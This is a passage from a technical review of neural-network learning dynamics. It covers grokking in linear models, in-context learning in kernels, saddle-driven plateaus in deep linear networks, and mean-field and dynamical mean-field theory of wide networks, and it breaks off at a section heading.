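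Grokking has a simpler explanation in most linear models. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model with 1,000 input variables to match a random linear rule. They counted an answer as correct when its squared error was below 0.001. Training inputs drawn at random vary less in some directions than in others. Errors along the directions with less variation contribute little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they contribute fully to the error on new inputs.

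Both losses in this model are sums of decaying exponentials, so neither can plateau and then fall faster. The delay appears in the accuracy. As the loss falls from 100 times the threshold to a quarter of it, accuracy climbs from 8 to 95 percent, and the training loss passes through that range first. For a very strict threshold, the time between the two climbs is about

log(1/(1 − √q)) / (2η(1 − √q)²),

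where q is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for q = 0.1 and about 56,000 for q = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the smallest eigenvalue of the training data goes to zero there. That small eigenvalue is also what amplifies noise in double descent. Levi and colleagues conclude that the late jump can be an artefact of the accuracy measure and need not mark a change from memorizing to understanding.

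When a model has more features than examples, some directions in feature space never appear in the training data. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that this produces grokking for any fixed set of features, given enough features and examples, random initial weights and a little weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The initial weights along the unseen directions don't affect the training error, but they make predictions on new inputs worse until weight decay removes them. The training error therefore falls at a speed set by the data, and the test error falls later, at a speed set by weight decay.

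In the standard experiment, with 1,000 features, 100 examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, the bounds imply that fitting ends before roughly step 1,500 and generalization starts after roughly step 12,000. Dividing the weight decay by ten raises the second bound to about step 120,000 and doesn't change the first. A random-feature network with 10,000 neurons behaved similarly.

How sudden this looks depends on the plot's time axis. Xu and colleagues use a logarithmic one, which they describe as common practice for grokking. In the simplest case, with a target of zero and features of equal variance, the test loss is again a sum of decaying exponentials, so on a linear axis it falls fastest at the start and shows no plateau. The delay is real and proven, but it is not abrupt learning.

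In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) needed a more deliberate setup. They gave a linear model two training points and three useless extra inputs, with starting weights of 0.9 on the useless inputs and 0.0005 on the useful one. Validation accuracy lagged well behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and had caught up by about epoch 2,000. The delayed improvement did not occur without weight decay. They explain the delay as the result of training quickly finding a complicated solution that fits, after which the penalty on complexity slowly moves the model towards a simpler one.

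They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, kernel methods that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. In one of the tasks, only three of the 40 inputs were relevant. These experiments are weaker evidence about fixed features than the linear models are, because training adjusted the kernel's length scale and amplitude. The length scale determines which inputs count as similar, so changing it changes the eigenfunctions, and the loss is not convex in it. The experiments therefore show that grokking does not require a neural network, but not that it can happen with a fixed kernel.

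In classification, the test loss can get worse at first. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, trained a linear classifier with cross-entropy on two classes that differ cleanly along one axis and have strong random noise in d other directions. An ideal classifier puts all its weight on the useful axis. If d is more than half the number of examples N, some combination of the noise directions almost certainly separates the training classes by chance, and the classifier never stops using it. If d is less than half of N, no such combination exists, and test accuracy eventually reaches 100 percent.

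When the ratio is just below one half, the noise almost separates the classes. With 40,000 examples, Beck and colleagues saw the weights on the noise grow quickly towards a large but finite size, while the useful weight lagged behind. Test loss rose and later fell, and test accuracy improved long after training accuracy had. The delay becomes arbitrarily long only if the ratio approaches one half and the noise is also very strong. Beck and colleagues compare this delay to critical slowing down in physics, where a system takes longer to settle the closer it is to a transition.

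Test accuracy here depends only on the ratio of the useful weight to the typical size of the noise contribution. It is 69 percent when the ratio is 0.5 and 98 percent when it is 2. At late times the useful weight grows as the logarithm of training time, so quadrupling it requires raising the training time to roughly the fourth power. Once the noise weights have settled, accuracy therefore rises more and more slowly on a linear time axis. The training loss satisfies every condition of the convexity theorem and its decrease does not accelerate late in training, so someone watching only the loss would see no sign of the coming change in test accuracy.

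### In-context learning without feature learning

A fixed-feature model can also gain and lose in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the input without changing the model's weights. Many researchers associate this skill with learned internal mechanisms. Turnbull and Simon tested it with their pool of 16 linear rules, each a list of five weights. The kernel receives seven examples, each with five numbers and the rule's slightly noisy output for them, followed by five more numbers whose output it has to predict.

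The best predictor for the training rules averages all 16, weighting each by how well it fits the seven pairs, which amounts to memorizing the pool. The best predictor for new rules estimates the rule from the seven pairs by ridge regression. Only the first minimizes the training loss, so it is puzzling that training ever produces the second.

Turnbull and Simon resolve this by writing the memorizing solution as a sum of polynomials in the input numbers. The kernel learns these polynomials in order of degree, so it moves from the average rule to a general method and then to memorization.

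The average rule is the degree-one term. The second phase adds a degree-three term, which multiplies each example's output by its input and the new input. Summed over the examples, this term gives the model in-context learning, because it estimates the current rule from the context whether or not the rule belongs to the pool. With seven examples in five dimensions, it recovers about 7/13 of the rule on average, and the fraction approaches 1 as the context gets longer. In the third phase, the model memorizes the pool by adding terms of degree five and above, which pull this estimate towards the nearest of the 16 rules. These terms depend on the skewness and higher-order statistics of the pool, which would vanish if the pool were an infinite Gaussian sample.

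The kernel experiments cover only the first two phases, and even these required a purpose-built kernel that omits terms the task does not use, because a standard kernel would have needed far more data. To reach the third phase, Turnbull and Simon trained lazy random-feature networks on a slightly smaller problem with eight rules, using more than three billion fresh inputs. Error on new rules fell between about 100,000 and a million inputs and began to rise again after about ten million. In another run, they chose four rules in three dimensions so that the pool's mean was zero and its variance equal in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly and showed no memorization after nearly a billion inputs, so the number of rules evidently matters less than their statistics.

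Another experiment used 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers, which do learn features. Each was trained on a pool of 256 rules in eight dimensions, with 16 examples per context. The pools had the same mean and variance but differed in kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that measures how heavy the tails are. All the transformers first approached the general solution. Those with an ordinary pool started to memorize earliest, those with reduced kurtosis started later, and those with no kurtosis kept generalizing until training ended. The statistics that matter in the kernel theory therefore also control when these transformers memorize, although the experiment does not show that the transformers were lazy.

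*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* supports its title with random-feature results for linear rules with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient, and they leave natural language to future work. Their results don't imply that the ability arrives abruptly. In the random-feature network, the improvement on new rules was spread over roughly a tenfold increase in data. Because the inputs were always fresh, the smoothness guarantee covers the expected error on the pool's rules, apart from the noise of random batches. It doesn't cover error on new rules, which could therefore fall and then rise.

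### What still requires changing features

The training loss cannot plateau and later fall faster on a linear time axis if the model's output is linear in its trained weights, the loss is convex in that output, and plain gradient descent trains the model with small steps of constant size. If a network trained with such a loss and method does show a late acceleration in its training loss, its tangent kernel must have changed. A sudden change in accuracy or test loss is not enough to show that the kernel changed, and neither is a jump between models of different sizes or models trained on different amounts of data.

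## How multiplied layers produce a plateau and then a sudden drop

A network with only two weights can produce both a lazy learning curve and an abrupt one. It multiplies its input x first by b and then by a, so its output is abx. Suppose the correct output is σx, with σ positive, and that x² averages 1 over the training inputs. Then the loss is ½(σ − s)², where s = ab, and training only has to bring s to σ. A single weight could represent the same function, so the extra layer changes only how the network learns.

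### Two weights in a row

Under gradient flow the weights obey

da/dt = b(σ − s) and db/dt = a(σ − s).

Each layer's weight changes at a speed proportional to the other's, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamical feedback and uses it to explain several phenomena in deep networks.

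Both a² and b² change at the rate 2s(σ − s), so their difference δ = a² − b² stays the same throughout training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, used this conserved difference to solve the model. Since (a² + b²)² = δ² + 4s², the product obeys

ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s) = √(δ² + 4s²) · (σ − s).

The square root is the tangent kernel K. At x = 1, the derivative of the output is b with respect to a and a with respect to b, so K = a² + b². If s starts at zero, K grows from |δ| to √(δ² + 4σ²) during training.

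When |δ| is much larger than σ, the kernel barely changes. With δ = 10 and σ = 1, it goes from 10 to 10.2, and the error shrinks almost exactly as exp(−10t), as it would for a single mode of a fixed kernel. One weight is then much larger than the other, and nearly all the change is in the smaller one. Only the ratio of δ to σ matters, which agrees with the earlier finding that small labels move a network towards the lazy regime.

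When δ = 0, the two weights have equal size, and the equation becomes ds/dt = 2s(σ − s). Its solution is the logistic curve

s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) exp(−2σt)),

where s₀ is the starting value. This curve is S-shaped. The product grows slowly at first because the kernel is tiny, then quickly, and then slowly again because little error remains.

### When the loss speeds up

With a single error r = σ − s, the earlier formula for the second derivative of the loss becomes (2K² − dK/dt)r², so the fall accelerates only while the kernel grows faster than 2K² per unit of time. In this network dK/dt = 4s(σ − s), so the condition becomes

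2σs − 6s² > δ².

The left-hand side is largest at s = σ/6, where it equals σ²/6. A network that starts at s = 0 passes through that point on its way to σ, so the fall in its loss accelerates at some stage if and only if |δ| is below σ/√6, or about 0.41σ. At that threshold, the kernel ends training five times as large as it began.

The table shows one case on each side, with σ = 1 and s starting at zero. The losses are percentages of the starting loss.

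| Time | Loss, δ = 0.5 | Kernel, δ = 0.5 | Loss, δ = 0.01 | Kernel, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 22% | 1.17 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.87 | 77% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0% | 2.04 | 25% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0% | 2.06 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0% | 2.06 | 0% | 1.96 |

With δ = 0.01, the loss hardly moves during the first unit of time, and then about half of it disappears between times 2 and 3. At its fastest, it falls about 30 times as fast as at the start. With δ = 0.5, the loss falls fastest at the beginning, although the kernel quadruples. A network's kernel can therefore change a good deal while its learning curve still looks like that of lazy training. With δ = 0.4, just below the threshold, the speedup is hardly visible, because the loss falls less than one percent faster at its peak rate than at the start.

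The plateau resembles a learning-rate warm-up that the network produces by itself. Since dr/dt = −Kr, the error r equals its starting value times exp(−∫K dt). As a function of the accumulated kernel ∫K dt, rather than time, the error decays exponentially for every δ. The plateau is the period when K is too small for this integral to grow much.

### How long the plateau lasts

If δ = 0, σ = 1 and the product starts at 0.0001, each weight starts at 0.01. The product reaches one half at time ½ ln(9,999), or about 4.6, and takes ½ ln(81), or about 2.2, to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final value. The loss falls to 90 percent of its starting value at time 3.1 and to 10 percent at time 5.0. The later time is 1.6 times the earlier one, compared with 22 times for a single mode of a fixed kernel.

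Shrinking the starting product from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ doubles the wait to 9.2 but leaves the duration of the rise at 2.2. Measuring time in units of ln(σ/s₀) turns the curve into the logistic template for a genuine transition, with S = 2σ ln(σ/s₀) as the system size. The curve approaches a step as the initial weights go to zero, but it does so slowly, because the same reduction in the starting product only doubles S, from about 18 to about 37.

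The plateau comes from the point a = b = 0, where both derivatives are zero and training would stop. This point is a saddle: the loss falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs. Small initial weights place the network near the saddle. Gradient flow converges to the saddle if the weights start with exactly equal sizes and opposite signs, but random weights practically never start that way. A network that starts at s = 0 with a small positive δ escapes at about the same time as a balanced one with a starting product of δ/4.

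More layers make the saddle flatter. In a chain of D weights that all start at the same small value w₀, the product obeys

ds/dt = D s^(2−2/D) (σ − s),

which Saxe and colleagues derived for deep linear networks. For D = 2 and small s, the growth is exponential, so the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting size. For D of three or more, the relative growth rate of s is about Dσs^(1−2/D), which is tiny while s is small. The start is therefore much slower than with two layers, although growth then speeds up faster than an exponential would. The wait is then about

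1 / ((D − 2) σ w₀^(D−2)).

| Starting size of every weight | Time to half-way, 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes between 1.8 and 2.2 units of time at all three depths. A deep chain with small weights therefore spends nearly all of its training on the plateau. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, also find that as the initial weights shrink, the plateau lengthens logarithmically in two-layer networks and as a power law in deeper ones. They confirm the power law by solving the equation numerically.

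These waits depend on starting close to the saddle. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on handwritten digits, tuning the learning rate for each depth. When the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, whose product doesn't shrink or stretch any direction, training time did not grow with depth. It did grow when they used the usual scaled random weights, because the product of many such matrices shrinks most directions almost to nothing. So depth doesn't create a long plateau if the product of the layers starts at a reasonable size.

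### Many modes, learned in sequence

A full linear network has matrices in place of the two numbers. With one hidden layer, its output is W₂W₁x, and the target is another matrix applied to x. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance), the target matrix splits into independent modes. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction with a strength σₖ, called a singular value.

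Saxe and colleagues show that for suitably aligned starting weights, each mode follows the two-weight equation with its own σₖ, independently of the others. Suppose three modes have final strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and each starts at 0.0001. They reach half their final strength at times 1.3, 2.5 and 4.6, and each rise takes 2.2/σₖ. The strongest mode makes up 76 percent of the initial loss, so the loss drops steeply once and then falls in two smaller steps.

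The labels determine the order in which the network learns the three modes. It learns a mode faster when that mode's input-output relationship is stronger. A lazy linear network with the same whitened inputs would learn all three at the same rate, because its kernel weights every input direction equally.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree. Broad distinctions near the trunk correspond to strong modes and fine ones to weak modes. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, even though random weights do not satisfy the alignment condition. A network with tanh activations behaved similarly on this task, but Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

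Each plateau in such a sequence occurs near a saddle, where the network has learned some modes but has not begun to learn the next. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjecture that training from very small weights visits a series of these saddles, and that the rank of the product of the matrices, which is the number of independent modes the network uses, increases along the way. In one of their experiments, the loss of a four-layer network had three plateaus as it was trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three from a sample of its entries.

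The proof covers only the passage from the saddle at the origin to the next one. The theorem holds with certainty for up to three layers and with probability at least one half for deeper networks. The cost can be any smooth convex function of the product of the weight matrices, provided the zero matrix is not already optimal and there is a single strongest direction of descent at the origin. Training can therefore plateau even when the cost is convex in the network's output, if the output is not linear in the weights.

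The same study links the plateaus to the training regimes. As a linear network gets wider, initial weights larger than those under the mean-field scaling, or μP, place it very near a global minimum and far from any saddle. Smaller weights place it near a saddle and far from any minimum. In experiments with four-layer networks of width 100 and 1,000, the lazy scaling produced ordinary exponential-looking loss curves. Under the mean-field scaling, the curves began with a plateau of about the same length at both widths. With still smaller weights, the plateaus grew longer as the networks got wider. Since only the scale of the initial weights differed, this is fairly direct evidence that the scaling determines whether a plateau appears, at least in linear networks.

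### The kernel turns before the loss falls

In the two-weight network the kernel can only grow, because there is only one input direction. With several input directions it can also turn towards the task. For a network aᵀWx with hidden weights W and output weights a, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + |a|² x·x′.

The second term is the same for all input directions, but the first can become larger along some of them. Let β be the input direction that determines the label. When the inputs are whitened and the output is tiny, gradient descent increases a and the part of W along β but leaves the rest of W unchanged. Suppose that σ = 1 and that |a|² and the squared length of W along β both start at 0.0001. By time 2, both have grown about 27-fold, but the loss has fallen by only about half a percent.

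Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment. The kernel turns within a time of order 1/σ, however small the initial weights are, whereas in a two-layer network the time before the loss drops grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. By the time the loss falls, the kernel has almost stopped turning and only grows. In a network of D layers, the final kernel is D times as large along the task direction as along any other. For three or more layers, the times of alignment and of the drop in loss scale with the same power of the initial weight size, so the theory no longer guarantees a clear gap between them, though alignment still came first in simulations.

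They also observed the effect in nonlinear networks. For a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, alignment between kernel and labels rose and levelled off by about time 50, but the loss began to fall only at about time 300. So a network can change internally while its loss stays flat, and here the change in the kernel was an early sign that the loss would fall.

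In a network that aligns silently, the errors hardly change until the kernel has settled into its final shape, and after that only the speed of learning varies. The trained network therefore ends up close to kernel regression with its final kernel, while kernel regression with the initial kernel predicted its outputs badly. Such a network learns features but is still a kernel method, with a kernel learned from the data.

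The effect is weaker on raw data when the input directions have unequal variances. The kernel first turns towards a mixture of the task direction and the high-variance directions, then has to turn again while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues varied the degree of whitening for a ReLU network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With unwhitened images, the loss fell on many timescales instead of following one S-shaped curve, and alignment took longer to settle. The clean plateau and drop therefore depend partly on whitening, which many training pipelines omit.

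### A model of skills

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) apply the two-weight equation to a task that a linear network cannot solve. Each input contains 32 random bits and a marker for one of five skills. Each skill has its own three bits, and the answer is the parity of the marked skill's bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is even or odd. A skill's frequency is proportional to 1/k^1.6, where k is its rank, so the most common skill makes up about 59 percent of the data and the rarest about 5 percent.

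Their model receives the correct parity functions gₖ in advance and only has to learn how strongly to use each one:

f = Σₖ aₖbₖgₖ.

Each input belongs to exactly one skill, so the skills do not interact. Each skill's strength grows along a logistic curve at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency, so the fifth skill should take about 13 times as long to appear as the first.

A real network has to discover the parity functions, so the model includes one constant each for training time, amount of data and network width to account for this. Nam and colleagues fitted these constants to a two-layer network with a single skill to learn. The network took about 22 times as long to learn as with built-in functions, and needed about 800 examples of the skill and about four hidden neurons. The researchers then used the same constants to predict when a network trained on all five skills would acquire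 each one as time, data or width increased. The predictions matched the measurements quite well. In the model, for example, a training set needs about 1,350 examples to include 800 of the most common skill, and about 18,000 to include 800 of the rarest.

Only the prediction over time depends on multiplied layers. For data, the derivation matches regression with fixed functions, where the test error on a skill falls in proportion to its number of examples and reaches zero at 800. For width, the model's available functions go to the most frequent skills first. A model linear in its weights with the same built-in functions would make both predictions. The agreement on data and width therefore supports the idea of separate skills with unequal frequencies more than it supports any particular account of training.

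The real network took longer than the model to finish learning a skill, because several neurons contributed to the skill and matured at different speeds. As the amount of training data increased, the network improved more abruptly than the model did. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because the network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise. Across network widths, results varied a lot from run to run, and occasionally a network learned a rarer skill before a more common one.

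They also trained a transformer on the task with frequencies that fell somewhat more steeply, in proportion to 1/k^1.9. The time at which each skill reached 5 percent of its full strength grew as k^1.9, as the model predicts. But a fixed-feature model whose learning speed is proportional to frequency would predict the same exponent, so this test does not distinguish the two explanations. The shape of each skill's learning curve would distinguish them better than the order in which the skills are learned.

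### Limits of linear and decoupled models

Deep linear networks can represent only linear functions of the input, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes. They help isolate the effect of multiplied layers, but they show little about how a network constructs a feature that is nonlinear in the input. The skill model avoids that problem by building in the difficult functions. Its kernel changes greatly in size, but a fitted constant stands in for the entire process of discovering a feature.

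The model also describes a network that has to discover its features. Nam and colleagues speculate that this is because a real network discovers features in stages too. In their account, weights useful for frequent skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones, so the network mostly learns one skill at a time.

The formulas also show when the stages should overlap. Here, a skill starts when it reaches 5 percent of its full strength and finishes when it reaches 95 percent. With frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.6, the first skill finishes before the second starts if the initial strengths are below about 0.3 percent of full strength. For the tenth to finish before the eleventh starts, they would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of full strength. With many skills and realistic starting weights, the later stages must therefore overlap, and the total loss can look smooth even though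 each skill has an S-shaped curve.

The model can add skills together but cannot represent nonlinear interactions between them. It therefore makes no prediction about skills that depend on one another, such as a kind of reasoning that becomes possible only once several simpler abilities are in place.

The theory is much less complete for nonlinear networks. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), all previously known analyses of saddle-to-saddle training in deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear ones. Such an equivalence can hold near the origin for smooth activations like tanh, which is almost a straight line there, but ReLU has a kink at the origin. Experiments had already found several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, both with labelled data and in self-supervised training, which uses no labels. The paper analyses the escape from the first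 saddle.

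## What mean-field and dynamical mean-field theories say about wide networks

A nonlinear network with thousands of neurons per layer is too complicated to solve neuron by neuron. Mean-field theories simplify the problem by letting the width go to infinity, much as a gas with countless molecules is easier to describe than one with fifty. They keep the nonlinearity and let features change, so they can show whether feature learning in a wide network has to come with a sudden drop in the loss.

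### A layer as a distribution of neurons

With output scale 1/N, a network with one hidden layer computes the average of aφ(w·x) over its N neurons, where w is a neuron's list of input weights and a is its output weight. In the mean-field limit, a density ρ(a, w) therefore describes the network completely:

f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

Write Δ = y − f(x) for the label minus the prediction, which is the negative of the error r in earlier sections. If the learning rate is proportional to N, gradient flow on squared error moves each neuron with velocity

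da/dt = E[Δ φ(w·x)] and dw/dt = E[Δ a φ′(w·x) x],

where E is the average over the data. The other neurons affect this velocity only through Δ. Calling the velocity v, the density obeys

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv).

The right-hand side is the net flow of neurons into a point of weight space. The number of neurons in a region changes only when neurons cross its boundary. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen developed this description in 2018, as did Chizat and Bach.

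The width N does not appear in the velocity, so the features keep changing at infinite width.

The prediction is linear in ρ, so squared error is convex in ρ. The convexity theorem for fixed features still does not rule out plateaus here, because the loss is generally not convex along the paths that training can take. Training can only move neurons continuously through weight space, not remove them from one place and make them reappear in another.

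Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, study a case in which each neuron reduces to two numbers. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the label depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction u, so y = g(u·x). Each neuron's input weights have length 1. By symmetry, all that matters about a neuron is its output weight a and its overlap m = u·w with the hidden direction. In the limit, the loss is

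L = ½ Σₖ (gₖ − σₖ⟨a mᵏ⟩)²,

where gₖ and σₖ are the sizes of the degree-k parts of the target and the activation function, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over neurons. To learn the degree-k part, training has to bring ⟨a mᵏ⟩ to gₖ/σₖ. If that ratio is 1 and the overlaps are around 0.1, the linear part needs output weights of around 10 and the quadratic part needs around 100. Higher degrees are therefore hard to learn until the overlaps have grown.

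The two numbers change according to

ε da/dt = V(m) − ⟨a′ U(mm′)⟩

dm/dt = a(1 − m²) [V′(m) − ⟨a′m′ U′(mm′)⟩].

Here V(m) = Σₖ gₖσₖmᵏ measures how well a neuron matches the target, and U(mm′) = Σₖ σₖ²(mm′)ᵏ measures how much two neurons duplicate each other. V′ and U′ are their derivatives, and the averages are over the output weights a′ and overlaps m′ of all the neurons. The output weights learn 1/ε times as fast as the input weights. The input dimension d affects the dynamics only through the initial overlaps, which are about 1/√d in size and vanish as d goes to infinity.

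Berthier and colleagues prove that over a fixed training time, the loss of a finite network differs from the limit by at most a constant times 1/√d + 1/√N. The constant grows faster than exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is weak for long runs. The theory was much more accurate in simulations than the bound guarantees. The loss curve had the predicted shape with just 10 neurons and matched considerably more closely with 50.

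### One representative neuron per layer

This description does not carry over directly to deeper networks, because a neuron in the second hidden layer has N input weights and the dimension of its weight space therefore grows with the width. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) tracks what the neurons compute instead of their weights.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, write the equations compactly for one hidden layer. In a single training run, a typical neuron has an input h to its activation function and an output weight z, which evolve as

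h(x, t) = χ(x) + γ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_μ Δ_μ(s) g_μ(s) k(x, x_μ) ds

z(t) = ψ + γ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_μ Δ_μ(s) φ(h_μ(s)) ds.

The sums run over training examples x_μ, k(x, x′) is the inner product of two inputs divided by their dimension, and g_μ = φ′(h_μ)z is the neuron's gradient signal. The starting values χ(x) and ψ are Gaussian random numbers, with covariance k for χ and variance 1 for ψ. The prediction is the average over neurons, magnified by 1/γ:

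f(x, t) = ⟨z(t) φ(h(x, t))⟩ / γ.

At infinite width, the neurons become statistically independent copies of this one. Each neuron responds to the errors Δ, which depend on all the neurons together but not noticeably on any single one. One can therefore simulate a large random sample of neurons step by step and use its average as the prediction.

A deeper network adds a complication, because each layer receives features that are themselves changing. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derive the equations for L hidden layers. For layer ℓ they are

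hₗ(μ, t) = uₗ(μ, t) + γ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_α [Aₗ₋₁ + Δ_α(s) Φₗ₋₁] gₗ(α, s) ds

zₗ(μ, t) = rₗ(μ, t) + γ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_α [Bₗ + Δ_α(s) Gₗ₊₁] φ(hₗ(α, s)) ds.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ, α | two training examples, considered at times t and s |
| hₗ | input to the activation function φ of a typical neuron in layer ℓ |
| zₗ | signal that reaches the neuron from the layer above during backpropagation |
| gₗ | the neuron's gradient signal, φ′(hₗ)zₗ |
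| Φₗ | feature kernel, the average of φ(hₗ(μ, t)) φ(hₗ(α, s)) over neurons |
| Gₗ | gradient kernel, the average of gₗ(μ, t) gₗ(α, s) over neurons |
| uₗ, rₗ | Gaussian random functions that come from the initial weights, with covariances Φₗ₋₁ and Gₗ₊₁ |
| Aₗ | average response of φ(hₗ) at time t to a small change in rₗ at time s, divided by γ |
| Bₗ | average response of gₗ₊₁ at time t to a small change in uₗ₊₁ at time s, divided by γ |
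| Δ_α | label minus prediction for example α, under squared error |
| γ | richness, which Bordelon and Pehlevan write as γ₀ |

The kernels and responses inside the integrals take the arguments (μ, t) and (α, s). At the bottom of the network, Φ₀ is the input similarity k and A₀ is zero. At the top, the gradient kernel above the last hidden layer is 1 and the last B is zero. The responses A and B appear because the forward and backward passes use the same random initial weights, which correlates the two signals.

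The tangent kernel follows from the feature and gradient kernels at equal times, and it determines how the predictions change:

K(μ, α; t) = Σₗ Gₗ₊₁Φₗ, with ℓ from 0 to L

df_μ/dt = Σ_α K(μ, α; t) Δ_α(t).

These equations are circular. The kernels are averages over neurons, but the neurons' behaviour depends on the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve them with a loop:

1. Guess the feature and gradient kernels of every layer, for all pairs of examples and times.
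2. Draw many random functions uₗ and rₗ with the covariances that these kernels imply, and compute hₗ and zₗ for each draw. Each draw is one possible neuron.
3. Average over the draws to get new kernels and responses, and update the predictions and errors.
4. Repeat until the new kernels agree with the ones that went in.

The result is a single set of kernels that no longer depends on the random initial weights. These kernels give the loss curve, the predictions and the distribution of each layer's activations.

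### What happens as γ goes to zero

In the deep equations, γ multiplies everything that training adds to a neuron. When γ = 0, only the random parts remain, so h₁ = u₁. The covariance of u₁ is the similarity between inputs, which training does not change, so h₁ and its feature kernel stay fixed. That kernel is the covariance of u₂, so the second layer stays fixed too, and so on up to the last layer. Every gradient kernel also stays fixed, by the same reasoning applied from the top layer down. The tangent kernel therefore keeps its initial value, and the network follows the NTK theory of lazy training.

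As γ approaches zero, the output still learns because the factor 1/γ in the prediction magnifies the tiny changes in the neurons. With one hidden layer, expanding the average to first order in γ gives

f(x, t) = Σ_μ K₀(x, x_μ) ∫₀ᵗ Δ_μ(s) ds,

where K₀ is the initial tangent kernel. This is just the equation for a fixed kernel, integrated over time.

For small γ, the kernels change in proportion to γ², and Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the terms in γ and γ³ are zero. Reducing γ tenfold therefore reduces kernel movement about a hundredfold. The relative change in the tangent kernel is also proportional to depth. The expansion has no threshold at which feature learning begins. This is consistent with the discontinuous change in the infinite-width limit at r = ½, where r is Karkada's exponent, because r determines how γ scales with width, and for any r below ½, γ goes to zero as the network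 widens. If γ instead stays fixed as width grows, one can move gradually from lazy training to feature learning by increasing γ.

### Wide networks at fixed γ have continuous loss curves

For a fixed γ, a fixed dataset and a smooth activation function, both theories predict a loss that changes continuously with time. In the DMFT equations, training changes h and z only through integrals of finite quantities over the past, so h, z and the kernels computed from their averages cannot jump. The network's predictions change at the finite rate KΔ. In the mean-field equation, the loss is continuous because each neuron moves at a finite velocity.

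One can also bound how steep the fall gets. Under squared error, the loss L satisfies

−dL/dt ≤ 2λ_max L,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the current tangent kernel. To fall from 90 to 10 percent of its starting value, the loss therefore needs enough time for λ_max to accumulate to at least ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. A drop can only become instantaneous if the kernel becomes infinitely large, or if the plateau before it becomes so long that the drop takes a vanishing share of the total time.

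By Zhao's criterion, a genuine transition should sharpen as the system grows. Widening a network at fixed γ doesn't produce this sharpening, because the curves approach a smooth limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked this with convolutional networks of 250 and 500 channels trained to distinguish two classes of CIFAR images. At the same γ, the loss curves and kernel changes were largely the same at both widths.

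A linear network with one hidden layer shows how much γ matters. For whitened inputs and a target of size 1, DMFT gives the equation

dΔ/dt = −2√(1 + γ²(1 − Δ)²) Δ,

where Δ is now the overall size of the error. This is the two-weight example again with δ = 2/γ and a different unit of time. The loss can therefore speed up only if γ exceeds 2√6, or about 4.9. Solving the equation for several values of γ gives the following results.

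| Richness γ | Growth of the kernel along the task | Time to lose 10% of the loss | Time to lose 90% | Ratio of the two times | Fastest fall, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.026 | 0.58 | 22 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 0.026 | 0.53 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 times | 0.025 | 0.18 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 times | 0.012 | 0.030 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 0.0023 | 0.0042 | 1.8 | 150 |

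At γ = 1, the kernel grows by 41 percent along the task direction, yet the loss falls fastest at the start of training, so feature learning does not always produce a transition. In this model, the loss curve develops a pronounced plateau only when γ is far above 1, and the plateau emerges gradually as γ increases.

The richer networks in the table also learn faster at every stage. At γ = 1,000, the loss falls by its first 10 percent in less than a tenth of the time the lazy network needs. The plateau is long only relative to the even shorter drop that follows. In practice, though, the learning rate has to be small enough for the largest kernel the network develops. If the kernel grows a thousandfold during training, the steps must be about a thousand times smaller than the initial kernel would allow, so the plateau takes many steps.

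### Three limits that turn a steep rise into a jump

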